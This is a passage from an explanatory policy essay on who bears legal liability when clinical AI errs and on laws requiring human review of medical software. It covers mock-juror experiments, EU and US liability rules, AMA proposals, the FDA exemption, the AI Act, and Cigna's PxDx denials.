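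In a follow-up published in March 2026, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 people the brain case again. The AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) found a breach, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

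The second figure is close to the 56% who sided with the plaintiff in the earlier experiment when there was no AI. A first reading without the AI may therefore remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with it, although AJMC (2026) notes that nobody has tested whether it helps when the AI misses the abnormality too. The radiologist in both versions made the same mistake with the same result, so the participants were rewarding the way the radiologist worked. They could not tell whether the second reading was careful or took two seconds. (Whether reading first makes doctors more accurate is a separate question.)

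### The safest course for the doctor

Wei and colleagues use a simple model to show when a doctor who cares only about lawsuits should agree with an AI that gives no explanation. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is right and *L* the cost of taking full legal responsibility. If the doctor rejects correct advice, the cost is *L*. If the doctor follows wrong advice, the cost is only a share *s* of that amount, because the AI's maker may have to pay the rest. Agreeing is cheaper on average when

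(1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* < *p* × *L*

which is the same as *p* > *s*/(1 + *s*). A doctor who would bear the whole cost of following wrong advice should agree with any AI that is right more than half the time. If the maker would pay half, the threshold falls to one in three.

The result is more troubling if *p* is the chance that the AI is right about this particular patient. A doctor who has examined the patient and puts that chance at 40% would still be legally safer agreeing with the AI. A doctor who agreed in every case would be rubber-stamping its advice. The model fits diagnosis better than treatment. Under the model, rejecting correct advice always makes the doctor liable, but a doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives standard treatment is usually protected.

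Even in diagnosis, missing a disease carries more legal risk than raising a false alarm. A patient whose radiologist dismisses a correct AI flag may lose a chance of a cure and sue, while accepting a false flag usually leads to an unnecessary scan and some anxious weeks, which are seldom worth a lawsuit. Radiologists are therefore legally safer if they act on every flag and, when the AI finds nothing, order a test for anything that looks even slightly doubtful.

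Doctors practice defensive medicine when they depart from good practice to protect themselves, for example by ordering tests only to avoid being sued. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's studies, described the incentive in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He added that patients bear the discomfort of the extra tests and everyone shares the cost.

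Ordering an extra test, such as a CT scan, is careful rather than defensive when it can settle a real doubt. The scan may catch an error that neither the doctor nor the AI could have caught alone. But a doctor who sends every flagged patient for a scan is leaving the next department to tell true flags from false ones instead of reviewing the AI's output.

A third way to avoid trouble is to leave the tool switched off, so that there is no machine advice to contradict. *Artificial Intelligence on Call* (Dai and Singh, 2021) modelled a physician deciding whether to use an AI that could improve a treatment decision but also change the physician's liability. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Liability Concerns* (2023), the model predicted that doctors would use the AI least when they were unsure, which is when they would need it most. Some of Penda's clinicians, however, said they pressed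 the button for complex or unclear cases, though they worked under a different legal system.

For a radiologist, leaving the tool off may not even be the safest choice. Suppose that a radiologist working alone would miss 10 brain bleeds and that each patient sues. If the chance of losing a case equals the share of mock jurors who sided with the plaintiff, the radiologist would lose between five and six of them. Now suppose an AI flags seven of those 10 bleeds. If the radiologist ignores every flag, the expected losses rise to between six and seven. If the radiologist heeds just two of the flags, they fall to about five, because those two patients no longer have a reason to sue. The tool is a legal burden mainly to a radiologist who turns it on and then ignores it. (The calculation assumes that the tool doesn't cause new misses through automation bias.)

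None of these strategies requires the doctor to work out whether the advice is right. Having to write down a reason for accepting or rejecting it comes closer to requiring that. Sánchez cites Daniel Sokol's recommendation that clinicians record a justification other than that the AI said so. For example, a radiologist could note that a flagged spot has looked the same on scans for five years. Such a note would help in court, and the hospital could check it. But if doctors learn that any note is accepted, they will probably enter stock phrases, as they already do when they override drug alerts.

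### How much liability explains

Courts have so far decided very few cases about medical AI, so to predict how they might rule, Michelle Mello and a co-author analysed more than 800 cases involving AI or ordinary software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*. Sánchez reports that by September 2026, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

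More cases will probably follow. Berlin found that in Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than 10 years after its introduction, the first over CT after 8 years and the first over MRI after 4. Doctors can fear lawsuits before any reach court. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% named fear of being sued as a source of stress. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?"

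Clinicians' worries about accountability for AI errors vary too much for the law alone to explain them. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* pooled four surveys of staff who perform or assist with bowel examinations. In one British survey, 85% worried about who would be accountable for an AI's misdiagnosis. In another, with respondents from a similar mix of countries, only 19% did. The less worried group was much more familiar with AI, so experience with the tools may matter more than legal rules.

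The mock-juror experiments cannot show how often real doctors would lose. Most malpractice cases settle before trial, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. Real jurors also hear days of evidence and then have to agree with one another. Discussion could make them more careful, but it could also magnify the effect of an ignored flag on individual jurors' views. If 12 people are chosen at random and each has a 56% chance of favouring the plaintiff, as in the brain case without AI, about 56% of juries will start with a majority for the plaintiff. With the 73% support that followed an ignored flag, about 92% will. If juries usually side with their initial majority, ignoring a correct flag could increase a doctor's chance of losing by more in court than the experiment suggests.

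Doctors often do the opposite of what a fear of lawsuits would predict. Doctors at the Saudi hospital overrode 92% of drug interaction alerts, even though a plaintiff's lawyer could use a log showing that a doctor dismissed a correct warning. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment gave the AI too little weight even though no patient could sue them. Alert fatigue and overconfidence explain these results better than the law does.

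Liability also does little to explain why hospitals are slow to install tools. The English hospital trusts that bought chest-scan software have state cover for negligence claims, but contracts and computer systems still delayed them for months. Even with state cover, doctors can still face professional discipline. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received complaints about doctors' misuse of AI, according to Sokol's article.

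Fear of being sued is a more plausible reason for accepting flags than for ignoring them. Nobody has yet measured how many flags radiologists accept for that reason, but researchers could find out by comparing American states, many of which limit the damages a patient can win. If fear of lawsuits makes radiologists defer to AI, those in states with low limits should reject more flags than those elsewhere who use the same tool on similar patients.

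## Moving liability to developers, hospitals and insurers

A limit on damages reduces how much a doctor can owe after losing a lawsuit, but the patient still sues the doctor. Other reforms would make someone else pay, such as the company that developed the AI, the hospital that installed it or a public insurance fund. Each reform would also change who has a reason to prevent errors, and some could leave the doctor with little reason to check the AI's output.

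### Why liability settles on the clinician

Suppose a program and a radiologist both miss a tumour on a scan. The patient can win against the radiologist with an expert who testifies that a competent radiologist would have seen it. To win against the program's maker, the patient would usually have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which takes experts who can explain how the program works. Wei and colleagues expect patients to sue the doctor or the hospital because that is simpler, even when the software was at fault.

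They add that makers face less liability as long as a human user is in control. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by selling a tool as a source of advice for a doctor to review, whether or not the doctor will have time to review it.

In the United States, the learned-intermediary doctrine has a similar effect. A company that sells a prescription drug generally has to warn the doctor of its dangers, not the patient, because the doctor decides whether the drug suits the patient. Courts have extended the doctrine to many medical devices, and an AI developer could try to rely on it. But a doctor can weigh a drug's known side effects against a patient's condition, whereas a doctor who is warned that a program misses one tumour in ten still doesn't know which scans to distrust. The doctrine also deals mainly with failures to warn, so it offers a company less protection against claims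 that its product was badly designed.

Licence agreements can protect developers too. In 2023 the Alabama Supreme Court decided a wrongful death case about a HeartWise tool that screens patients for heart abnormalities. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer was not liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A contract usually can't take away the rights of a patient who never signed it, but it can help a developer argue that it never took on responsibility for diagnosis.

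That was one contract in one state, but Martin Hilbert, a professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, says in Tanner (2026), *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, that in most states the healthcare provider is the liable party. Both may be right, because a court can find more than one party liable for the same injury.

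When a developer loses in court, an indemnity clause can pass the cost to someone else. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify a developer and a jury orders the developer to pay a patient $1 million, the hospital has to reimburse the developer. A new law that made developers liable would change little if they could keep insisting on such clauses.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they barely control, and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

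One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. After ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off. The pilots then made serious mistakes, but they suddenly had to take over an aircraft that normally flew itself, with confusing readings and little practice at flying by hand at that height.

A clinician who approves wrong advice is not always a crumple zone. Physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped most of the dangerous doses, so one who approved such a dose could hardly claim that the error was impossible to notice. A better example of a crumple zone is a doctor whose patient waits too long because software rated the case as less urgent than it was, before the doctor knew about the patient.

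### Making the developer pay for a defective product

The European Union has revised its product liability rules to cover software, including AI. Member states must put the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. Makers are liable for injuries from a defective product even if they were not careless.

The patient still has to prove the defect and its link to the injury, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the link, as long as the patient shows that it is likely. The maker also can't exclude its liability to the patient by contract, so a licence like HeartWise's would not by itself defeat a claim.

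Making claims easier to prove matters because few Europeans brought them under the old rules. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, or just over one per country per year. They blame this partly on the cost of litigation, which rises with a product's complexity.

They also identify a problem that easier proof does not solve. The directive calls a product defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account how the maker presents it. A program that misses a tumour has performed badly, but lawyers could dispute whether it was unsafe. If the maker said the program finds 90% of tumours and it does, a patient whose tumour is among the 10% it misses may have no claim. The patient's case would be stronger if the program found only 70%. A maker that presents the program as an aid for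 a radiologist who reads every scan can also argue that nobody was entitled to rely on the program alone.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims that depend on proving fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. Because claims against makers are becoming easier, some patients may sue the maker instead.

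Developers who expect to pay for injuries have more reason to test their products in new hospitals and to fix faults quickly. But patients seldom sue over false alarms, so a developer could protect itself by making the program flag more scans, which would leave clinicians with more false alarms.

### When the hospital requires the tool

Clinicians often can't choose whether to use a tool. A hospital selects a sepsis model, sets its alert threshold and decides how many nurses will respond to the alerts. It can also compare thousands of alerts with what happened to the patients, which no single nurse can do. In a November 2026 policy, the AMA argues that whoever requires the use of a particular AI product, whether a hospital, an insurer or a technology vendor, should be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

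American hospitals already have to pay for their employees' negligence in many cases, but the patient first has to show that an employee was negligent. Under the AMA's policy, a hospital could be responsible even when the nurse or doctor did nothing wrong. The hospital would then have a financial reason to count false alerts before buying a model, and to switch off a model that doesn't work on its patients.

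A hospital could try to avoid this responsibility by calling the tool optional while making it hard to refuse. Penda's clinicians did not have to follow red flags, but managers ranked clinicians by how many they left unresolved. A law on mandated tools would have to specify whether such pressure counts as a requirement.

At a Newsweek conference on AI in health, Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will be responsible for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Hospitals worry about clinical errors, and about agents that act outside their protected systems and expose patients' records.

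### Developers that insure their own AI

LumineticsCore, the autonomous eye test originally called IDx-DR, decides whether a patient needs to see a specialist. No doctor reviews the images first, so there is no reviewer to blame for a wrong result. The maker accepts liability for the tool's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance. A clinic would still be responsible for failing to act on a referral.

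This arrangement gives the developer a direct financial reason to reduce errors. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a company performs 100,000 tests a year and misses 1,000 cases of disease, and that one miss in 200 leads to a $200,000 payout. The five payouts cost $1 million, or $10 per test. Halving the misses would save $5 per test, which is a large sum when Medicare pays about $45 for each one. An individual doctor might miss a few cases a year and never face a claim, and so would learn little from such errors.

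Doctronic, a company testing AI prescription renewals in Utah, has also obtained malpractice insurance, according to Tanner. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Anderson thinks the insurance could be a sign that technology companies will accept some liability, and says that Utah was considering shared liability. An insurer was willing to put a price on the risk, but it will take years of claims to establish whether that price was right.

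Both companies chose narrow tasks. An eye test has two main results, and a renewal continues a drug that someone has already prescribed. The risk of a chatbot that answers any medical question would be much harder to price, and the developer could blame many errors on what the doctor typed.

### Compensation without finding fault

Sweden and New Zealand compensate injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. Swedish healthcare providers must carry patient insurance, which covers injuries that better care could have avoided, including some caused by faulty equipment or a missed diagnosis. Patients can still sue, but they seldom do. In New Zealand, the public Accident Compensation Corporation pays for treatment injuries, and patients generally can't sue for compensation for injuries it covers.

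Under such a scheme, a patient whose tumour was missed would not have to find out whether the radiologist or the software was more to blame. It would also remove most of the legal reason for clinicians to refuse AI or to agree with it defensively. They would still have a reason to be careful, because patients can complain and regulators can discipline doctors.

The disadvantage is that developers may escape liability too. If the fund pays for every injury and can't recover the money from the maker of a faulty program, the maker loses less by selling it. The fund could make up for this by using its claims to identify programs that repeatedly cause injuries, but somebody would have to record which software each clinician used.

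The Swedish mammography trial, in which AI helped readers find more cancers, took place under this kind of system. American radiologists have more reason to fear being sued for dismissing a flag, so they might call back more healthy women if they used the same AI.

### The American Medical Association's proposals

In October 2026 the AMA published a framework under which AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). Later that month it published another, which divides liability among physicians, developers and health systems and targets indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA argues, much as Elish does, that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and harm to patients when much of the AI's development and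 deployment is outside their control (summarised in Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

In November the AMA also called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended, Bettelheim reports. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. That month, the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* ruled out licensing AI, so the organisation wants physicians to keep their authority but bear less of the liability.

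The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from these laws, but its principle is reasonable. It believes responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. In one of its examples, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to check it. The developer or the hospital could have made the software display the date of each result.

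The principle is harder to apply when several parties could have prevented the harm. A physician might have noticed the outdated diagnosis by asking the patient one question. The protection would also depend on what "as intended" means. If a program's instructions tell physicians to verify every recommendation, a physician who approves one without reading it has not used the program as intended and would lose the protection. That would preserve a reason to check, but developers could then shift the blame back to physicians by writing instructions that no busy physician can follow.

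Hospitals generally agree with the AMA that developers and vendors should monitor how well their systems perform, because buyers find it hard to spot flaws in a system they can't see inside. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has argued about FDA rules rather than liability. It wants the agency to keep its current methods for evaluating devices that use generative AI, and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But without some monitoring after sale, hospitals and injured patients would find it harder to show that a product was at fault.

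### What prescribers think about responsibility

In its comments on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA also says that worries about liability "create hesitation around adoption". LaRocco and colleagues asked 136 American prescribers about AI that prescribes without a clinician reviewing each decision. Three-quarters were physicians and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Most worked in one university-linked hospital system, and 86% already used AI at work.

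At most 5% of them supported autonomous prescribing for new prescriptions or for renewals of high-risk drugs. For renewals of low-risk drugs, support was 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them. About two-thirds would not permit AI to prescribe unless it automatically passed uncertain cases to a clinician, using confidence scores that match how often it is right. Only 5.3% wanted AI companies to set the confidence threshold for passing cases on.

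The clinicians then read four stories in which a patient had a serious reaction to a drug that an AI had prescribed. In two of them, the AI acted without alerting anyone. In the other two, it reported its confidence and passed the case to a clinician, who agreed with the prescription. The participants rated the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient, each from 0 to 5.

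In all four stories, they gave the three organisations more responsibility on average than the two individuals. The gap was smallest when an AI with low confidence had passed the case to the clinician. But the average for individuals includes the patient, whom they held least responsible of all, so it doesn't show that they blamed the clinician less than each organisation.

The paper's participants rated a clinician who had reviewed the case as 0.16 points more responsible when the AI had reported low confidence than when it had reported high. The abstract makes a stronger claim, that clinicians were willing to accept liability only when the AI's transparency let them make a decision under acknowledged uncertainty. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests, because the comparison was exploratory and participants were judging a clinician in a story, not agreeing to accept liability for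 their own mistakes. One respondent wrote that if clinicians were responsible at all, "I would never want to use AI". Another thought that clinicians who take on liability should be paid for it.

LaRocco and colleagues suggest dividing liability according to why the AI was uncertain. If several treatments are reasonable and the evidence doesn't favour one, the clinician who makes the final choice would be responsible. If the AI is uncertain because its training data included too few similar patients, responsibility for a bad outcome would fall more naturally on the developer. This would encourage developers to find out where their systems are weak, but it would also tempt them to present gaps in that data as hard medical choices.

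A developer that is liable only for decisions its AI makes alone would also have a reason to refer too many cases to clinicians. If the AI refers 300 of 10,000 renewals, a clinician with 25 hours to review them could spend five minutes on each. If it refers 3,000, the clinician has 30 seconds for each and is liable for all of them.

### How much liability the reviewer should keep

The model by Wei and colleagues can show how each reform would change the legal advantage of agreeing with an AI. In their version, a doctor who rejects correct advice bears the full cost of the harm, and one who follows wrong advice bears a share *s* of it. Let *r* be the share for rejecting correct advice, so that a reform can reduce that too. If *p* is the chance that the AI is right, agreeing is legally safer when

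*p* > *s*/(*s* + *r*)

| Doctor's share for following wrong advice | Doctor's share for rejecting correct advice | Agreeing is safer if the AI's chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |

The third row shows what could happen if a law protected doctors who follow an AI but not those who disagree with it. Doctors would be legally safer agreeing with even the most doubtful advice. The AMA's November proposal could have this effect in diagnosis, because when a doctor rejects correct advice and the patient is harmed, the AI product did not cause the injury. To avoid encouraging deference, a law would also have to protect reasonable disagreement.

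If the two shares are equal, the doctor minimizes legal risk by choosing whichever answer is more likely to be right, even when both shares are small. But small shares give the doctor less reason to spend time finding out which answer that is. Suppose an error exposes the doctor to an average of $1,000 in liability, since most errors never lead to a claim, and a thorough check takes $15 worth of time and would reveal any error. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, approving its advice unchecked carries an expected liability of $20, so the check is worthwhile. If an insurer takes on half of the liability, the doctor's expected liability falls to $10 and the check is no longer worthwhile. The same happens if the doctor keeps full liability and the AI's error rate falls to 1%. So as AI improves, the threat of a lawsuit gives doctors less reason to check its advice.

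Doctors also check AI advice because they care about their patients, so relief from liability might reduce checking less than this calculation suggests. Relief from liability also wouldn't cure alert fatigue or overconfidence, which lead doctors to reject good advice too. No study has yet randomly assigned clinicians to different liability rules and measured both how often they catch the AI's errors and how often they override correct advice.

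A compromise would leave clinicians liable for errors they had a fair chance to catch and make developers or hospitals pay for the rest. Courts would then need to know what a competent clinician catches under the same conditions. In Taib and colleagues' mammography study, the typical reader found most of the cancers the tool had missed when reading without it, but fewer than half when reading with it. A reader who overlooks such a cancer while using the tool has done no worse than most colleagues would have with it, although most would have found the cancer without it. There is a good argument for making the hospital pay for that error, because it decided that radiologists would read with the tool.

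## Laws that require a human reviewer

While liability rules decide who pays after an error harms a patient, other laws try to prevent the harm by relying on a person to check the software. American device law exempts some software because a clinician can check its advice, the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and California allows only a licensed professional to deny care on medical grounds. None of these laws requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

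### The American test of independent review

In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the FDA's control. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four conditions for this exemption. Software has to meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
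2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or advises a health care professional, rather than a patient.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its advice, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Because of the first condition, software that reads X-rays, mammograms or photographs of the eye is always a medical device, even if a doctor could easily check its output. The exemption is for software that works from notes, prescriptions and test results.

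To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software needs, how they built it and how well it performed in studies. The output should also show which facts about the patient led to the advice and point out any missing information. A doctor treating kidney failure, for example, would see which guideline the software applied, how the patient fitted that guideline and which test results the software could not find.

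Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because, in the FDA's view, the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations, for which it cites a single paper from a 2004 aerospace conference. It doesn't define "urgent", and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the same uncertainty existed under the 2022 version. The guidance does give pairs of examples:

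| The FDA does not intend to regulate | The FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain | Does so for back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during the operation from near real-time measurements |
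| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings |

The left column reflects a change the FDA made in January 2026. Previously, software generally had to offer a list of options, because the FDA thought a single answer directed the clinician's judgment. Now the agency won't enforce its device rules against software that gives a single answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions, which is close to what MYCIN did.

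*A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation. The change weakens review in one way, because a doctor who sees one option only has to agree with it instead of choosing among three. But long lists also cause problems, as when QMR's users had to sort through irrelevant suggestions.

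A more basic weakness is that software can pass the test even if clinicians never review its advice. The FDA counts drug interaction alerts as exempt when they draw on drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. A doctor can look up the source of such an alert, but doctors at the Saudi hospital overrode 92% of theirs and probably looked up few of the sources first.

The rules may soon change again. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, describes the FDA's approach as rating a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber supports this approach, which would make human review a matter of degree. Under the current test, software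 either allows independent review or doesn't.

### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that develops a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text, requires the developer to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the user, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

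Bauer points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) that a regulator can see whether a hospital has appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer can catch errors. Being aware of automation bias also does little to protect against it. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

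Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until two competent people have separately confirmed it, although lawmakers can waive this for police and border control. The article has no similar rule for systems that diagnose cancer.

These duties don't bind hospitals yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL sets out:

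| High-risk AI | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for listed uses, such as job screening and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some medical software falls under the earlier date because the listed uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that were not ready. It also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements where a product's own safety law already gives equal protection, so the duties for medical devices could still change before 2028.

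### California's law and Cigna's signatures

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act took effect in January 2025. It applies when a health insurer uses an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" to help judge whether care is medically necessary. Software may approve care, but only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue may deny, delay or change it on medical grounds. That person must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. The law sets no minimum time for this review.

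Insurers' doctors were signing denials long before this law. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), by Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica and Patrick Rucker of The Capitol Forum, described a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The system checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments that Cigna considered acceptable for the diagnosis, and put those that didn't match in a batch for a company doctor to reject. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 rejections took about 10 seconds.

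Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours altogether. At three minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy nearly 50 doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool rather than AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures. It also said nobody loses care because of PxDx, since the review happens after treatment. That is a fair point about health, but patients whose claims Cigna rejects may still have to pay the bill.

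Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of one case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, to go forward. The patients argue that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and that signing the output of PxDx does not count as one. The judge ruled on whether they had a valid legal claim, not on whether their account of PxDx was true.

Cigna's point that PxDx isn't AI would matter under the European Act, which is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. California's law covers any software tool, whether or not it is AI. A doctor can't consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so it is hard to see how denials on medical grounds at that speed could comply with that law. But state insurance law generally doesn't apply to plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans with insurance through work.

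### Time, authority and the cost of disagreeing

The doctors who signed PxDx denials were qualified to judge them, so a law that specified only the reviewer's qualifications would have changed nothing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* considers oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, and says an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to fix it. Even a qualified doctor can't recognise a problem with a denial without opening the patient's file.

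More time doesn't help a reviewer who lacks the authority to disagree. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need in a rehabilitation centre. Managers told staff to keep actual stays within 1% of the prediction. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so an employee who thought a patient needed two more days could hardly act on that judgment without missing the target. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide and did not make coverage decisions.

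Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without risking their jobs. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for Cigna, told ProPublica in 2024 that her managers tracked how fast she worked and threatened to fire her for being too slow. She had been checking patients' records and finding mistakes in the summaries nurses had prepared for her. Cigna said it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly. In a system like this, approving a recommended denial takes less time than overturning it, so a speed target penalises reviewers who disagree, even if no manager ever mentions disagreement.

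These are individual cases, and both companies dispute what they show. Still, they point to conditions that a regulator could check without judging any medical decision.

| Rule | Time per case | Authority to disagree | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Excludes urgent decisions | Takes it for granted | Not covered |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Not specified | Required | Not covered |
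| California's 2025 law | No minimum, but the reviewer must consider the patient's history | Required for denials | Not covered |

An older California law comes closest to filling the last column. It requires health plans to show that financial and administrative managers don't hinder medical decisions. A regulator could apply the same idea to AI by asking what speed targets reviewers have, how many times each reviewer disagreed with the software, and what happened afterwards. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are a step in this direction. According to Bauer, under these guidelines a high-risk system stays in that class if the person added to review it can't in fact overturn its output.

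### Do these laws make bad systems look acceptable?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that requiring a human reviewer can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies then do harm because they let a government defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who signs off on it, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

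Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

Some medical evidence counts against the first part of his argument. Physicians in the intensive care simulation stopped most of the dangerous doses, and experts confirmed that most of the disputed nodule flags in LungIMPACT were false, so people can apparently review some outputs well. But this evidence supports his remedy, because nobody could have known which reviews worked without testing them. PxDx closely fits his warning, since a doctor's signature made an automatic rejection look like a medical decision.

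Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price blame vague laws more than human limits. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they argue that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, take over when the system fails, give reasons for a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, accept responsibility or just slow the process down.

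Each of these jobs needs different conditions. To correct PxDx's errors, a doctor needs the patient's records and several minutes. To explain a denial, a doctor needs to know the rule behind it and be available to the patient. A limit on how many claims a doctor may sign per hour would be enough to slow down mass denials, and the doctor's skill would hardly matter. If a law names the job, a court can also test whether it was done. But lawmakers often want several of these things at once, and one tired reviewer may not be able to provide them all.

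### Keeping someone answerable

Requiring a human reviewer may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A doctor who signs a denial can be identified, can be questioned in court about the reasons for it, and can lose their licence. The patient can also appeal to someone who can change the decision. In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) argues that authority and accountability should both stay with the clinical expert, but warns that the expert may be only "nominally in the loop". Gitau adds that the AI Act leaves open who is responsible when a clinician and an AI reach a harmful decision together.

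Appeals can correct mistakes missed in a hurried first review. Nick van Terheyden, a patient in ProPublica's report, fought Cigna's refusal to pay for a vitamin D test and eventually won. But few people appeal, and ProPublica found that Cigna had expected only about 5% to appeal one kind of PxDx denial. Suppose that 10% of the 300,000 denials were wrong. If patients appealed 5% of those 30,000 denials and won every time, 28,500 wrong denials would remain.

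PxDx therefore had a named doctor and a route of appeal, but most patients got little from either. The signature would have meant more if the doctor could have explained each decision. This defence also doesn't show that a person must approve every output in advance. Where reviewers introduce more errors than they fix, requiring their approval for the sake of accountability harms patients' health. An organisation could instead name someone who answers for the system's decisions and handles appeals, as long as patients can safely wait for an appeal.

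### A model of how large a penalty can be

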